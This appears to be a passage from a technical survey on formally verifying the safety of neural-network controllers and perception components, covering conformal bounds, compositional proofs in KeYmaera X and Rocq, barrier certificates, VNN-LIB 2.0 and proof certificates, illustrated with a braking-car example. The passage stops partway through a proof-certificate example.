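If the order of bright and dark 20-step stretches is unknown, Watson and colleagues look for a condition φ on the probabilities of the aircraft's possible states. Whenever φ holds at the start of a stretch, bright or dark, the risk of failure during that stretch must be at most ε, and φ must hold again at the end if the aircraft has not failed. If φ holds at the start of the first stretch, the risk over k stretches, in any order, is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε = 3%, the risk over ten stretches is at most about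 26%.

This rule covers any mixture of the listed conditions, but not a condition without its own data, such as fog. In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) study an aircraft that lands with the help of a camera. They use a perception contract to find, rather than specify in advance, the environmental conditions, such as lighting, under which the system remains stable. The operator could then restrict the aircraft to those conditions, although the evidence that the contract holds within them still comes from samples.

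### If the bound holds for 99% of frames

Test data can support a claim such as "the error is at most 0.5 metres in 99% of frames", but not "in every frame". For the braking car, an error in the remaining 1% can cause a crash. The car never drives faster than 2 metres per second, so it is at least 1 metre from the wall after three readings, whatever they are. After that, errors of 0.5 metres or less can bring it to within about 0.5 metres of the wall, and from there a single reading that is far too high makes it hit the wall.

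Take a run of 100 readings, as in the earlier example of the failing brakes. The invariant guarantees safety if none of the last 97 readings is out of bounds. How likely this is depends on how the bad frames are spread over different runs:

| Spread of the bad frames | Chance of at least one bad frame among the 97 |
|---|---|
| All frames are bad in 1% of runs, and none in the others | 1% |
| Each frame is bad independently of the others | 62% |
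| No run has more than one bad frame | 97% |

All three cases are consistent with the claim that 99% of frames are within the bound. The percentages are upper limits on the collision risk, because a bad reading could also be too low, which makes the car slow down.

Assuming that errors are independent can also make a system look too safe. Suppose the good readings are exact, so the car stays more than 1 metre away until a bad one occurs. One bad reading moves the car forward by at most 1 metre, so a collision takes at least two. If errors are independent, the chance of two or more bad readings in ten is 0.43%. If instead 1% of runs take place in fog that makes every reading far too high, the car crashes in all of those runs, and the risk is 1%.

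Successive camera frames usually show almost the same scene, so errors often persist from one frame to the next. The TaxiNet chain does not capture this because it draws each new estimate based only on the true state. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) defines a chain whose states are pairs of true and estimated states, so the next estimate can depend on the previous one, which allows for some persistence.

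### Bounds for whole runs

Engineers can avoid assumptions about successive frames by using conformal prediction to collect statistics on whole runs. For example, an engineer might record 199 runs and rank them by the largest error in each. If a new run comes from the same source, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 190th smallest recorded error. If that error is 0.5 metres, the braking car has at least a 95% chance of completing a run of the same length safely, however the errors within the run are related.

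As with surrogates, it can help to bound the error separately in different regions. Suppose the car's readings can be wrong by 1.5 metres when it is more than 3 metres from the wall, but only by 0.3 metres when it is closer. With a single bound of 1.5 metres, we can't prove that the car avoids the wall. With separate bounds, we can prove that a car more than 3 metres away is still more than 2 metres away at the next reading, because its speed is limited, and that a closer car stays at least 0.7 metres away.

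*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) automates this division with a search algorithm that chooses the regions and gives each a share of the permitted failure probability. With two regions and 2.5% for each, the bound in each would be the 195th smallest of 199 errors, and both bounds would hold together in at least 95% of runs. A reachability tool such as Verisig then computes the reachable set, using the error bound for whichever region the system is in. This set contains the whole run with the same probability.

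*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) presents an earlier version of the method, which gave much smaller reachable sets than time-varying bounds on a benchmark in which a car has to climb a hill. Geng and colleagues confirmed this with camera images on the same benchmark and with laser measurements on a one-tenth-scale racing car. The more detailed division produces more branches, because a set splits when it overlaps several regions. Their tool merges similar branches to keep the number manageable, which makes the sets somewhat larger.

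The 95% applies to runs whose starting states follow the same distribution as the recorded ones. It is not guaranteed for the worst starting state, which may be rare in the data. It is also an average over all the sets of 199 runs the engineer might have recorded, and the true figure for any one set typically differs from 95% by one or two percentage points.

New weather invalidates the bound, and a new controller can too, because it may take the system into different states. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that the contract for a perception component should list the conditions that such a bound depends on, and that the component should report "unknown" when they do not hold.

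The number of recorded runs also limits how small a failure probability conformal prediction can bound. A bound of one in a million requires at least 999,999 runs.

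## How can a proof cover unlimited running time?

An invariant can cover unlimited running time, whereas conformal bounds hold only for runs of a fixed length and reachability tools stop after a fixed number of control periods. However, it is difficult to prove that every step preserves the invariant when each step includes a network that a theorem prover cannot handle.

### Dividing the proof in two

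The compositional rule of Daggitt and colleagues gets round this difficulty with a property ψ that connects the network to the rest of the system. Someone must prove two statements:

1. The trained network N has property ψ.
2. For every function f that has property ψ, the system W(S(f)) is safe.

A network verifier proves the first statement and a theorem prover checks the second. Together, the two statements imply that W(S(N)) is safe, because N is one of the functions f. The network's weights do not appear in the second statement, so if engineers retrain the network, only the first statement needs a new proof.

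For the braking car, let ψ be the property that at every distance x from 1 to 5 metres, the function outputs a speed v with v ≥ 0 and 0.5·v ≤ x − 1.

We first show that any function with this property keeps the car between 1 and 5 metres from the wall. The car starts between 4 and 5 metres away. If it is x metres away at a reading, its distance t seconds later is x − tv. This is never more than x, because v is not negative. For t up to 0.5, it is also at least x − 0.5v, which is at least 1 because 0.5v is at most x − 1. These bounds hold between readings as well as at them.

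The network also has property ψ. Between 1 and 3 metres its speed is x − 1, and half of that is no more than x − 1. From 3 to 5 metres its speed is 2, and half of that is 1, which is less than x − 1 because x − 1 is at least 2. A network verifier can check this by searching for an x between 1 and 5 where N(x) is negative or 0.5·N(x) exceeds x − 1. The query involves only linear inequalities.

A person has to choose a ψ that is strict enough for the system proof to succeed, but not so strict that good networks fail it. The loosest choice that works for the car is T·v < x, since any faster speed would take the car to the wall before the next reading. With T = 2.5, the network violates this condition at every distance from about 1.67 to 5 metres, so a verifier would find the fault that it could not detect by checking only the network's range of speeds.

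### Hybrid programs and control envelopes

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, derive ψ automatically from an existing safety proof. Their method, VerSAILLE, starts with a proof about a hybrid program in differential dynamic logic, the logic of KeYmaera X. Hybrid programs have these building blocks:

| Program | Effect |
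|---|---|
| u := e | Sets u to the value of e |
| u := ∗ | Sets u to any number |
| ?Q | Continues only if Q is true |
| x′ = e & Q | Follows the differential equation for any length of time during which Q stays true |
| a; b | Runs a, then b |
| a ∪ b | Runs either a or b |
| (a)∗ | Repeats a any number of times, including none |

If a is a program, the formula [a]Q means that Q is true after every possible run of a. The safety of the braking car, with the network left out, becomes

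A single formula can cover unlimited running time by describing a loop that repeats any number of times, as the final ∗ does here: 4 ≤ x ≤ 5 → [(u := ∗; ?(0 ≤ 0.5u ≤ x − 1); c := 0; x′ = −u, c′ = 1 & c ≤ 0.5)∗] x > 0. The formula states that if x starts between 4 and 5, it is still above 0 after any number of repetitions. Each repetition chooses any u that satisfies 0 ≤ 0.5u ≤ x − 1, resets the clock c to 0, and lets x decrease at rate u for at most 0.5 time units.

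The differential equation may stop at any moment, so the formula also covers positions between readings. The condition c ≤ 0.5 sets only a maximum time between readings, so a proof would also cover a timer that sometimes takes a reading early.

The first two instructions, which choose any speed and then test it, form a control envelope. An envelope permits a set of actions instead of prescribing one. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, illustrate this with a car almost identical to this one. The car sets its velocity v directly, and its envelope permits any v for which p + Tv > 0, where p is the car's position. Since v is negative when the car drives towards the wall, this is the loosest condition from the previous example. Prebet and colleagues recommend making an envelope as general as possible, because one proof then covers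 every controller that stays inside it.

### From the envelope to the network

VerSAILLE carries the proof over from the envelope to a network in four steps:

1. A person proves in KeYmaera X that the envelope is safe, using an invariant, or takes such a proof from earlier work.
2. A technique called ModelPlex derives a monitor formula from the envelope. The formula relates the values before the controller acts to the values afterwards, and it is true only if the envelope permits that change.
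3. A network verifier looks for a state that satisfies the invariant but in which the network's output makes the monitor formula false.
4. If there is no such state, a general theorem guarantees that the system stays safe when the network replaces the envelope.

For the braking car, the monitor formula is 0 ≤ 0.5u⁺ ≤ x − 1, where u⁺ is the new speed, together with the condition that the controller leaves x unchanged. The property ψ is that this formula holds wherever the invariant holds.

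To state the theorem in step 4, Teuber and colleagues need to express the network as a hybrid program. They use what they call a nondeterministic mirror. For the braking car it is

u⁺ := ∗; ?(u⁺ = N(x)); u := u⁺.

The mirror program can pick any number, but its test accepts only the network's real output, so the program behaves exactly like the network. The full test would describe every neuron, but nobody has to write it out or load it into KeYmaera X, because the theorem requires only that such a program exists. Teuber and colleagues proved that one exists for a large class of feedforward networks, including those with ReLU or sigmoid neurons.

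The theorem follows by induction. The invariant holds at the start. Whenever it holds, the network's action satisfies the monitor formula, so the envelope permits that action. The original proof shows that the invariant still holds after any action the envelope permits. Every run of the system with the network is therefore also a run of the system with the envelope, and all of those runs are safe.

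The query in step 3 is decidable if the conditions are polynomial and the network is made of polynomial pieces, as ReLU networks are. This is consistent with reachability for ReLU loops being undecidable, because a person has already supplied the invariant.

Networks usually behave sensibly only within the range of values they were trained on. VerSAILLE can therefore add a test to the program to discard any run that leaves this range. The resulting proof covers the system only while it stays in that range.

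### Conditions with squares and products

The braking car's condition is linear because the car can change its speed instantly. A real car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed. In Teuber and colleagues' main example, a car follows another one that drives at constant speed. Let p be the gap between them, v the rate at which the gap changes (negative if it is closing), and B the strongest possible braking. The invariant is

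p > 0 and v² ≤ 2Bp,

which means that full braking would still prevent a collision. The monitor formula also contains products of speed and acceleration, and it combines its inequalities with nested "and" and "or". Most network verifiers accept only linear inequalities in a fixed arrangement.

Teuber and colleagues therefore built Mosaic, which breaks such a query into pieces that an ordinary verifier can handle:

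1. It encloses each polynomial inequality between simpler conditions made of straight pieces.
2. It divides the inputs into regions where each linear condition on the inputs is either true everywhere or false everywhere. Each region gives one query, which lists all the forbidden outputs for that region.
3. It runs the network verifier on these queries without the polynomial conditions.
4. If the verifier reports a violation, Mosaic takes the surrounding region in which the same ReLUs are active. The network is a linear function plus a constant there, so Mosaic can substitute that function for the network and ask an SMT solver whether the region contains a violation of the original polynomial condition.

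Suppose the braking car can drive at up to 4 metres per second and needs u²/2 metres to stop from speed u, and a condition requires u²/2 ≤ x. For speeds from 0 to 4, u²/2 is never more than 2u, so it is enough to prove that 2u ≤ x. The verifier finds that this fails at x = 2.5, where u = 1.5 and 2u = 3. This point lies in a region between 1 and 3 metres where the speed is x − 1. The SMT solver searches that region for an x with (x − 1)²/2 > x and finds none, so the violation was a false alarm.

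The problem given to the solver has one unknown for each network input and none for the neurons, which keeps it small. Because Mosaic can resolve every false alarm in this way, it is complete for ReLU networks. The division into regions in step 2 means the verifier never analyses the same inputs twice. For one of the aircraft networks below, a simple expansion of the formula could have produced up to 39 trillion cases, while Mosaic produced about 19,000 queries.

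### Cruise control

Teuber and colleagues trained two cruise controllers by reinforcement learning, one with two layers of 64 ReLUs and the other with four. They analysed all gaps up to 100 and all relative speeds between −200 and 200, with at most 0.1 seconds between control decisions. Each analysis took between 47 and 300 seconds, depending on the network and the precision of the straight-line approximations.

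The larger network chose an unsafe action for about 3% of inputs, and some of these actions led to crashes in simulation. In one crash, the gap was about 5 and closing at about 25. With B = 100, full braking would have used only 25²/200, or about 3.1, of that gap, so the crash was avoidable.

Because Mosaic lists all the unsafe regions, Teuber and colleagues could start about 13% of the new training runs inside them. After they repeated the process twice, the retrained network was safe except at gaps below 0.08 with relative speeds between −2 and 0.1, where an emergency brake would have to take over. The proof for all other states took 124 seconds and holds for trips of any length, whereas the bounded-time tool NNV needed 711 seconds to cover 0.1 seconds of driving from 0.009% of the states. Six general-purpose solvers, including Z3 and dReal, failed to settle the same query about the retrained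 network.

### Airborne collision avoidance

The second test used networks for the vertical part of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration is developing. These networks do the same job as the VerticalCAS networks in the tool competition but are larger, with six hidden layers of 45 neurons each. Jeannin and colleagues had already proved that an envelope for this problem was safe, so Teuber and colleagues could reuse it.

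The analysis covered every case within the networks' input range in which the other aircraft flies level. The table gives the result for each piece of advice the pilot may have received last.

| Previous advice | Result | Total time (hours) | Unsafe regions | Time to the first one (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Proved | 0.35 | 0 | – |
| Do not descend | Proved | 0.28 | 0 | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Refuted | 5.45 | 49,428 | 0.04 |
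| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Refuted | 5.18 | 34,658 | 0.08 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | Refuted | 4.05 | 5,360 | 0.97 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | Refuted | 4.89 | 11,323 | 0.36 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | Refuted | 3.66 | 5,259 | 1.39 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | Refuted | 4.45 | 7,846 | 0.53 |

In one counterexample, the network has told the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. It then orders a descent, and the aircraft nearly collide 6 seconds later. The number of regions does not measure how dangerous a network is, because the regions differ in size and their number depends on how the ReLUs divide the inputs.

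In both proofs, Teuber and colleagues ignored the advice "clear of conflict", as Jeannin and colleagues had, so a network that wrongly gave this advice would still pass. They also found counterexamples for both proved cases when the other aircraft climbs or descends. The proof for "do not climb" needed the exact check in Mosaic's last step because the linear approximation alone gave false alarms.

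A third example, a Zeppelin that must avoid obstacles in gusty wind, shows that good test results can be poor evidence of worst-case safety. The trained controller flew for 30,000 time steps without a crash, but the analysis found that it could choose unsafe actions in large parts of its input space. A crash requires a particular sequence of gusts, and such sequences were extremely rare in the tests because each gust was drawn at random.

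### The car in the crosswind

VerSAILLE uses a theorem proved on paper to connect the KeYmaera X proof to the result about the network. Daggitt and colleagues instead combine the two inside a general-purpose theorem prover. They write ψ in a language called Vehicle, whose compiler translates it into queries for the verifier Marabou and an assumption for the prover.

Their first example is the car in a crosswind, whose network reads the last two sensor values and changes the car's velocity. Suppose the car was at position p and is now at q, measured from the centre of the road. Its velocity and the wind together moved it by q − p. If neither changed, its next position would be q + (q − p) = 2q − p. The ideal change of velocity is therefore p − 2q, which would take the car to the centre.

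The network receives only the sensor's readings, so ψ refers to those. If the current and previous readings are both within 3.25 units of the centre, the network's output must be less than 1.25 away from the previous reading minus twice the current one.

The numbers in ψ are just large enough for an induction. Three things can push the next position away from the centre:

- The sensor's errors are at most 0.25 each, and the current one counts twice, so they contribute at most 0.75.
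- The network's deviation from the required value contributes less than 1.25.
- The wind can shift by at most 1.

These add up to less than 3, so the car's next position is less than 3 units from the centre. The next reading is therefore less than 3.25, and ψ applies again. The wind can reach any strength, provided that it never shifts by more than 1 at a time.

Daggitt and colleagues completed this proof in the provers Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. The example is deliberately simple. Its model moves the car in discrete steps, so the theorem does not cover the car's positions between steps.

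### The medical device

Their second example has continuous dynamics. A device gives a patient the antibiotic vancomycin at regular intervals, and a neural network chooses each dose based on the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. Too much vancomycin can damage the kidneys, so the concentration must never exceed a limit, C_safe.

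The model treats the body as a single container of volume V. At time t after a dose D, the dose contributes

C(D, t) = (D/V)·a/(a − b)·(e^(−bt) − e^(−at))

to the concentration, where a describes how fast the body absorbs the drug and b how fast it eliminates it. This contribution rises to a peak at time ln(a/b)/(a − b) and then falls. The total concentration is the sum of the contributions from all doses.

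The peak is always the same multiple K of the dose. With a = 3.5 and b = 4.5, for example, K is about 0.323/V. The property ψ is that for every concentration c from 0 to C_safe, the network chooses a dose D with

c + K·D ≤ C_safe.

If the limit is 20 and the current concentration is 12, the new dose may add at most 8 at its peak. The system proof also assumes that the time between doses is at least as long as the time to the peak. The contributions of all earlier doses are therefore falling when the device gives a new dose, so the total afterwards never exceeds c + K·D. Induction on the number of doses extends this to treatment of any length.

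The exponentials and derivatives appear only in the Rocq proof, while ψ is linear in the network's inputs and output, so Marabou can check it directly without anything like Mosaic. K is usually irrational, so the query uses rounded values, and Rocq checks that the rounding is conservative.

Daggitt and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLUs. They included ψ in the training objective, and Marabou proved that the trained network satisfies ψ. The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long and uses roughly 200 definitions and lemmas from existing libraries. The team had to add some mathematics to those libraries, including a lemma about the derivative of the larger of two functions. They believe this is the first proof in a general-purpose theorem prover that a continuous system with a neural controller is safe for unlimited time.

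The Rocq theorem holds for any distinct positive a and b, but Marabou checks the network for one set of values at a time. In *Vancomycert*, which develops the case study further, an operator passes a patient's values to Vehicle on the command line. A patient with different values needs a new query but no new Rocq proof.

The theorem has some limits when applied to patients. More accurate models of vancomycin divide the body into several containers. In the published definitions, any drug already in the blood at the start affects only the first dose and does not count towards the total concentration. The theorem therefore bounds the true total only for patients who start with none, although the same argument could probably include the initial amount. ψ also only rules out overdoses, so a network that never gave any medicine would satisfy it.

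### Learning the invariant

In all these proofs a person found the invariant. A barrier certificate is a way of searching for one automatically. It is a function B that assigns a number to every state. For a system that moves in steps, *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) defines it by three conditions:

- B is at most 0 in every starting state.
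- B is greater than 0 in every unsafe state.
- From any state x that is not unsafe, the next state's value is at most λ·B(x), for some constant λ between 0 and 1.

If B(x) is at most 0, the third condition keeps its next value at or below 0. "B(x) ≤ 0" is therefore an invariant, and the system never reaches an unsafe state.

For the braking car's readings, B(x) = 2·ReLU(1 − x) − 1 works with λ = 1. It equals −1 at 1 metre or more from the wall, which includes all the starting states, and is at least 1 at or beyond the wall. A car 1 metre or more away stays at least that far away, so B remains −1, and a closer car does not move, so B does not change. The certificate gives the invariant x ≥ 0.5, which differs from the earlier one but also proves that the car never hits the wall.

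This B is a network with one ReLU neuron. In a neural barrier certificate, B is a network trained to meet the three conditions, using the same cycle of training and verification as Abate and colleagues' neural abstractions. Older methods searched for polynomial certificates, which restricted them to polynomial systems, as *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) explains.

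The verification step is hard because the third condition combines the controller, the plant and two copies of B. In continuous time, the condition concerns the rate at which B changes as the system moves. A ReLU network has no derivative at its kinks, so *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* develops a separate condition for certificates that are ReLU networks.

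Teuber and colleagues wrote in 2024 that certificates for continuous systems with neural controllers had been verified only for controllers with a single linear layer. More recent papers try to make verification faster. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) uses the kind of bounds used in leading network verifiers, and *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains certificates on sets of states.

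A certificate also depends on the exact behaviour of the plant. Suppose the braking car's timer slows from 0.5 to 1.2 seconds. A car 3 metres away now moves to 0.6 metres, and B rises from −1 to −0.2. The old certificate therefore fails the third condition, even though the car is still safe. Replacing B with (10/3)·ReLU(0.6 − x) − 1 restores the proof. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* studies such repairs, in which the controller stays the same and a program adjusts a neural certificate to new conditions.

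Daggitt and colleagues object that a neural certificate puts the core of the safety argument into another network that nobody can interpret. They also describe such certificates as unverified, but that objection applies only if nobody checks the three conditions. A certificate that passes a sound check proves safety as firmly as an invariant written by a person, though it gives an engineer less insight into why the system is safe.

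### Contracts for Simulink models

Many engineers design control systems in Simulink, a graphical language in which blocks represent components and lines carry signals between them. In *Formal Verification of Intelligent Hybrid Systems that are Modeled with Simulink*, Adelt, Liebrenz and Herber (2021) apply the compositional idea to Simulink models that contain a component trained by reinforcement learning. They write a contract for the learned component in differential dynamic logic and translate the rest of the model into a hybrid program. They then use the contract in place of the component to prove in KeYmaera X that the whole system is safe.

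For the braking car, the translation would turn the timer and the car's motion into a program like the one above. The contract would assume that x is at least 1 and guarantee that 0 ≤ 0.5u ≤ x − 1.

Adelt and colleagues use the contract to generate a monitor that checks the component's actions while the system runs, so the trained network itself is not verified. The method therefore works for networks of any size and even for a component that is still learning.

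A designer can also use contracts to verify the conventional part of a model in pieces. The University of Münster's *Service-oriented Abstraction and Verification of Hybrid Simulink Models with Simulink2dL* describes how the designer gives each subsystem a contract, translates and verifies the subsystems one by one, and then replaces them with their contracts to verify the whole system. That proof can then provide a contract for use within a larger system.

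The main case study is a robot that moves around a factory among other moving machines. The researchers proved that it never collides with them, in versions with two and six machines and in one with a disturbed distance sensor. The proofs use contracts for the other machines too, including a limit on their speed.

### When the network violates the condition

The four approaches require different work from people, and they respond differently to a network that fails.

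| Approach | What people must supply | What happens if the network fails |
|---|---|---|
| VerSAILLE with Mosaic | An envelope with an invariant and a KeYmaera X proof, unless a published one fits | Mosaic lists all the unsafe regions |
| Vehicle with a theorem prover | A model of the system, ψ, and a proof that ψ is sufficient | The verifier gives a counterexample, and the system theorem does not apply to this network |
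| Neural barrier certificates | A model of the plant, the starting and unsafe states, and a design for the certificate network | The search ends without a certificate, which may be the fault of the controller or of the search |
| Simulink contracts | A Simulink model, the contracts, and guidance for the KeYmaera X proofs | The monitor detects the forbidden action during operation |

A violation of ψ does not prove that the system is unsafe. A network that stopped the braking car half a metre from the wall would violate 0.5·v ≤ x − 1 without causing a collision. An engineer can then try a looser ψ, such as 0.5·v < x, and repeat both proofs. If the violation leads to an accident, as with the cruise controller, the network needs more training or some protection during operation.

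Prebet and colleagues also found many violations in two networks for highway driving. They describe two forms of protection based on the monitor formula. In the first, a fallback controller takes over whenever the network outputs a forbidden action. The braking car, for example, could stop, which always satisfies ψ. The second, called a shield, suits networks that assign a probability to each possible action. It selects the most probable action that the formula permits, so it interferes less with what the network has learned.

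A fallback must be safe in every state where it may have to take over. This is easy for a car that can always brake, but some systems have no obvious safe action. For these, Prebet and colleagues see an advantage in verifying the network before anyone uses it.

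## How do we know that the translation is correct?

Three kinds of error can undermine a result such as "proved". People can misread the original system's notation, a translation tool can change the system's meaning, and the verifier can give a wrong answer. In the first two cases, the proof may be valid but apply to a different system from the original.

### The same node name with two meanings

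Behaviour-tree libraries use the same names for nodes that behave differently. Suppose the braking car runs a sequence with two children. The first checks that the wall is more than 1 metre away, and the second drives the car 1 metre closer and returns "running". If the sequence restarts from its first child at every tick, the car keeps checking the distance and stops 1 metre from the wall. If it resumes at the child that was running, the car checks the distance only once and drives into the wall.

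Serbinowska and colleagues equate a sequence in the Python library PyTrees with the version that starts again, which the C++ library BehaviorTree.cpp calls a "reactive sequence". PyTrees has no counterpart to BehaviorTree.cpp's "sequence with memory". The drone controller in which they found the skipped battery checks came from BT2Fiacre, a tool that follows BehaviorTree.cpp, so they could not recreate it exactly. They built the closest equivalent and a second version that keeps its memory in explicit variables instead of in nodes. nuXmv took 87 seconds to check the height limit on the first version and 0.5 seconds on the second, so even a small change in how a tree stores its memory can greatly affect the analysis time.

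According to Serbinowska and colleagues, no two behaviour-tree tools share an input format or node semantics. For example, a "parallel" node in PyTrees runs its children one after another, while some other tools run them at the same time. The researchers recreated two examples from another tool, BT2BIP, and their tool found the same specifications false as BT2BIP did. This is some evidence that the recreated trees behave like the originals, but only for those specifications.

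### ONNX and VNN-LIB

The network file for a VNN-LIB query is usually in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a format that stores a network as a graph of operations with their weights. The query describes a counterexample to the property being checked. To prove that the braking car's speed never exceeds 2 between 0 and 5 metres, an engineer writes that the input lies between 0 and 5 and the output is above 2. The property holds if the verifier finds no solution. If the engineer forgets to reverse the condition and writes "at most 2", the verifier finds a solution and reports a violation even though the property is true.

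Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no formal grammar, so every tool had its own parser, and the parsers accepted slightly different languages. Users could not specify in a query whether its numbers were exact real numbers or the rounded numbers that computers use. Queries could also become very long. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a robustness property that takes one line to write in mathematical notation but a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB.

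Some properties could not be expressed directly. Suppose we want to prove that the braking car never drives more slowly when it is further from the wall. A counterexample consists of two distances, x ≤ x′, with N(x) > N(x′), so the query requires two evaluations of the network. Engineers worked around this by merging two copies of the network into one ONNX file. The verifier then checked a file that nobody would deploy, and it could not reuse results about one copy for the other.

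In version 2.0, the query can declare the network twice and mark the second declaration as "equal-to" the first. The label "isomorphic-to" is for two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Every input and output now has a declared number type and shape, and typing rules prevent errors such as comparing a whole-number output with 0.5. An engineer who writes the type "real" explicitly permits the verifier to ignore the rounding in the deployed network.

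*VNN-LIB 2.0* defines the meaning of a query relative to a "network theory", which lists everything a network format must supply, including its number types and the mathematical function that each network file computes. When the ONNX format changes, only the network theory has to change. *VNN-LIB 2.0* also formalises the whole standard in the theorem prover Agda to check that it is consistent.

ONNX still has no formal semantics. Cordeiro and colleagues found that its documentation describes convolution, the basic operation of most image networks, in a single sentence without a formula. In 2024, a working group began to define a subset of ONNX precisely, but it has not announced a release date. People also convert trained networks into ONNX largely by hand, and nobody verifies the conversion.

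Version 2.0 has spread quickly. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 came with a version 2.0 query, and that ready-made parsers exist for several programming languages. Tools could process most of these queries and used version 1.0 for the rest. The organisers want to use only version 2.0 next year.

### Compiling one specification for several tools

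A compositional proof needs the property ψ in several forms. A training program needs a formula that measures how badly a network violates ψ, a network verifier needs queries, and a theorem prover needs an assumption. If people wrote each form by hand, the network could satisfy one version of ψ while the system proof relied on another. Daggitt and colleagues therefore use the Vehicle compiler to generate all the forms from a single specification.

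For training, Vehicle's compiler has to find which parts of the specification have derivatives. For a network verifier, it has to find parts that are non-linear or that alternate between "for every" and "there exists". It does both with its type checker, which normally catches mistakes such as adding a number to a truth value. The compiler reruns the type checker for each purpose, with different types for the built-in operations.

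Theorem provers such as Agda and Rocq also distinguish Booleans from propositions. A Boolean is a truth value that the prover can calculate, such as whether 3 ≤ 0, while a proposition is a statement that needs a proof. "N(x) ≤ 2 for every x" has to be a proposition, because the prover does not contain the network. Machine-learning engineers may not know this distinction, so Vehicle uses one type for both and works out which one each expression should be.

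Suppose a specification defines a function neg, meaning "not", and uses it both in the condition of an "if" and in front of a "for every" statement. The compiler then proceeds as follows:

1. It replaces each Boolean operation with a version that could be of either kind.
2. It collects constraints from the context. The condition of an "if" must be a Boolean, and a "for every" statement must be a proposition.
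3. It solves the constraints, which shows that the specification needs neg in both forms.
4. It creates a separate copy of neg for each form.

The result is a specification in an intermediate language in which every choice is settled. For each of the four provers, Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, fewer than 1,000 lines of compiler code turn the specification into a file the prover can read. By comparison, Vehicle's links to training and verification tools take about 64,000 lines.

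Daggitt and colleagues prove that the translation into the intermediate language preserves meaning, assuming that the type checker, the constraint solver and the copying step work correctly. The proof does not cover the code that writes the final files for the provers, or the code that produces queries for the verifier Marabou. Users therefore have to trust the compiler as well as Marabou.

The generated files that Daggitt and colleagues print for the car in the crosswind may contain a translation error. The specification rescales each sensor reading x before the network receives it. The Agda and Imandra files calculate (x + 4)/8, but the Rocq file calculates x + 4/8. For x = 2, the results are 0.75 and 2.5. The missing brackets may only be a printing error. If the real file lacked them too, the Rocq proof would rest on a property that Marabou had never checked.

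In Rocq and Imandra, the verified property is an axiom, a statement accepted without proof. In Isabelle/HOL, it is an assumption within a named context, so it does not affect theorems outside that context. Vehicle also records a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of the network file that Marabou verified. The Agda and Rocq versions can use this hash to detect whether somebody has since replaced the network, but the Isabelle/HOL and Imandra versions cannot yet do so.

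### Testing a translator against a reference version

BehaVerify generates a nuXmv model and a Python program for the robot from the same description of a behaviour tree. A proof about the model is useful only if the Python program behaves the same way. BehaVerify therefore also generates a Haskell program that closely follows the formal definition of a tick and doesn't use any behaviour-tree library.

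Serbinowska and colleagues use the Haskell program as a reference in differential testing, which means running several versions of the same system and comparing the results. If the drone is at (0, 1) after two ticks in one version and at (0, 0) in another, at least one translation is wrong.

They also run 406 automatic tests whenever someone changes the code, and check that nuXmv finishes its analysis of three example models. These tests can cover only some of the possible trees. Differential testing also misses errors that all versions share, and all three versions here use the same program to read the original description.

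### Wrong answers from verifiers

The penalties in VNN-COMP 2026 show that even leading verifiers sometimes give wrong answers. ACT, one of the penalised tools, has a built-in test for such errors. It runs the network on sample inputs and checks that each neuron's value lies within the bounds the verifier calculated. If the verifier calculates an upper bound of 2 for the braking car's first ReLU on some interval, but the ReLU outputs 3 at a point in that interval, the code must contain a mistake. ACT's own penalties show that the test does not catch every error, since it only checks the inputs it samples.

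Rounding tolerances can also make it hard to decide which answer is wrong. Suppose a query asks whether the braking car can reach a speed of 1 at distances up to 1.9999 metres. It cannot, because its speed there is at most 0.9999. But earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance when they checked the conditions in a query. With a tolerance of 0.0001, a distance of 2 metres would count as a permitted input and give a speed of exactly 1. The organisers could then have had to accept both "proved" and "refuted" as correct.

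Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the conditions exactly. If the output misses its condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still receives its points, but the organisers do not use the counterexample to penalise tools that reported a proof.

### Proof certificates

Anyone can check a reported violation by running the network on the counterexample. A reported proof is harder to check because it covers infinitely many inputs. Verifying the verifier itself would be one solution, but this is difficult because verifiers are large programs built for speed. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) reported that no SMT solver was known to have been verified in an interactive theorem prover.

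A more practical solution is for the verifier to produce a certificate that a much simpler program can check. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added this feature to Marabou. The certificate contains a tree of the case splits in the verifier's search, the numbers needed to check each branch, and lemmas that derive tighter bounds on individual neurons (*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, 2025).

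Suppose a certificate has to show that the braking car never reaches a speed of 2.1 between 0 and 5 metres from the wall. If y₁ and y₂ are the outputs of the two ReLUs, a counterexample must satisfy y₁ − y₂ ≥ 2.1. The tree splits on the second ReLU:

- Off: x ≤ 3 and y₂ = 0. A lemma derives y₁ ≤ 2 from x ≤ 3. A counterexample needs y₁ ≥ 2.1, and adding the two inequalities gives 2.1 ≤ 2, which is false.
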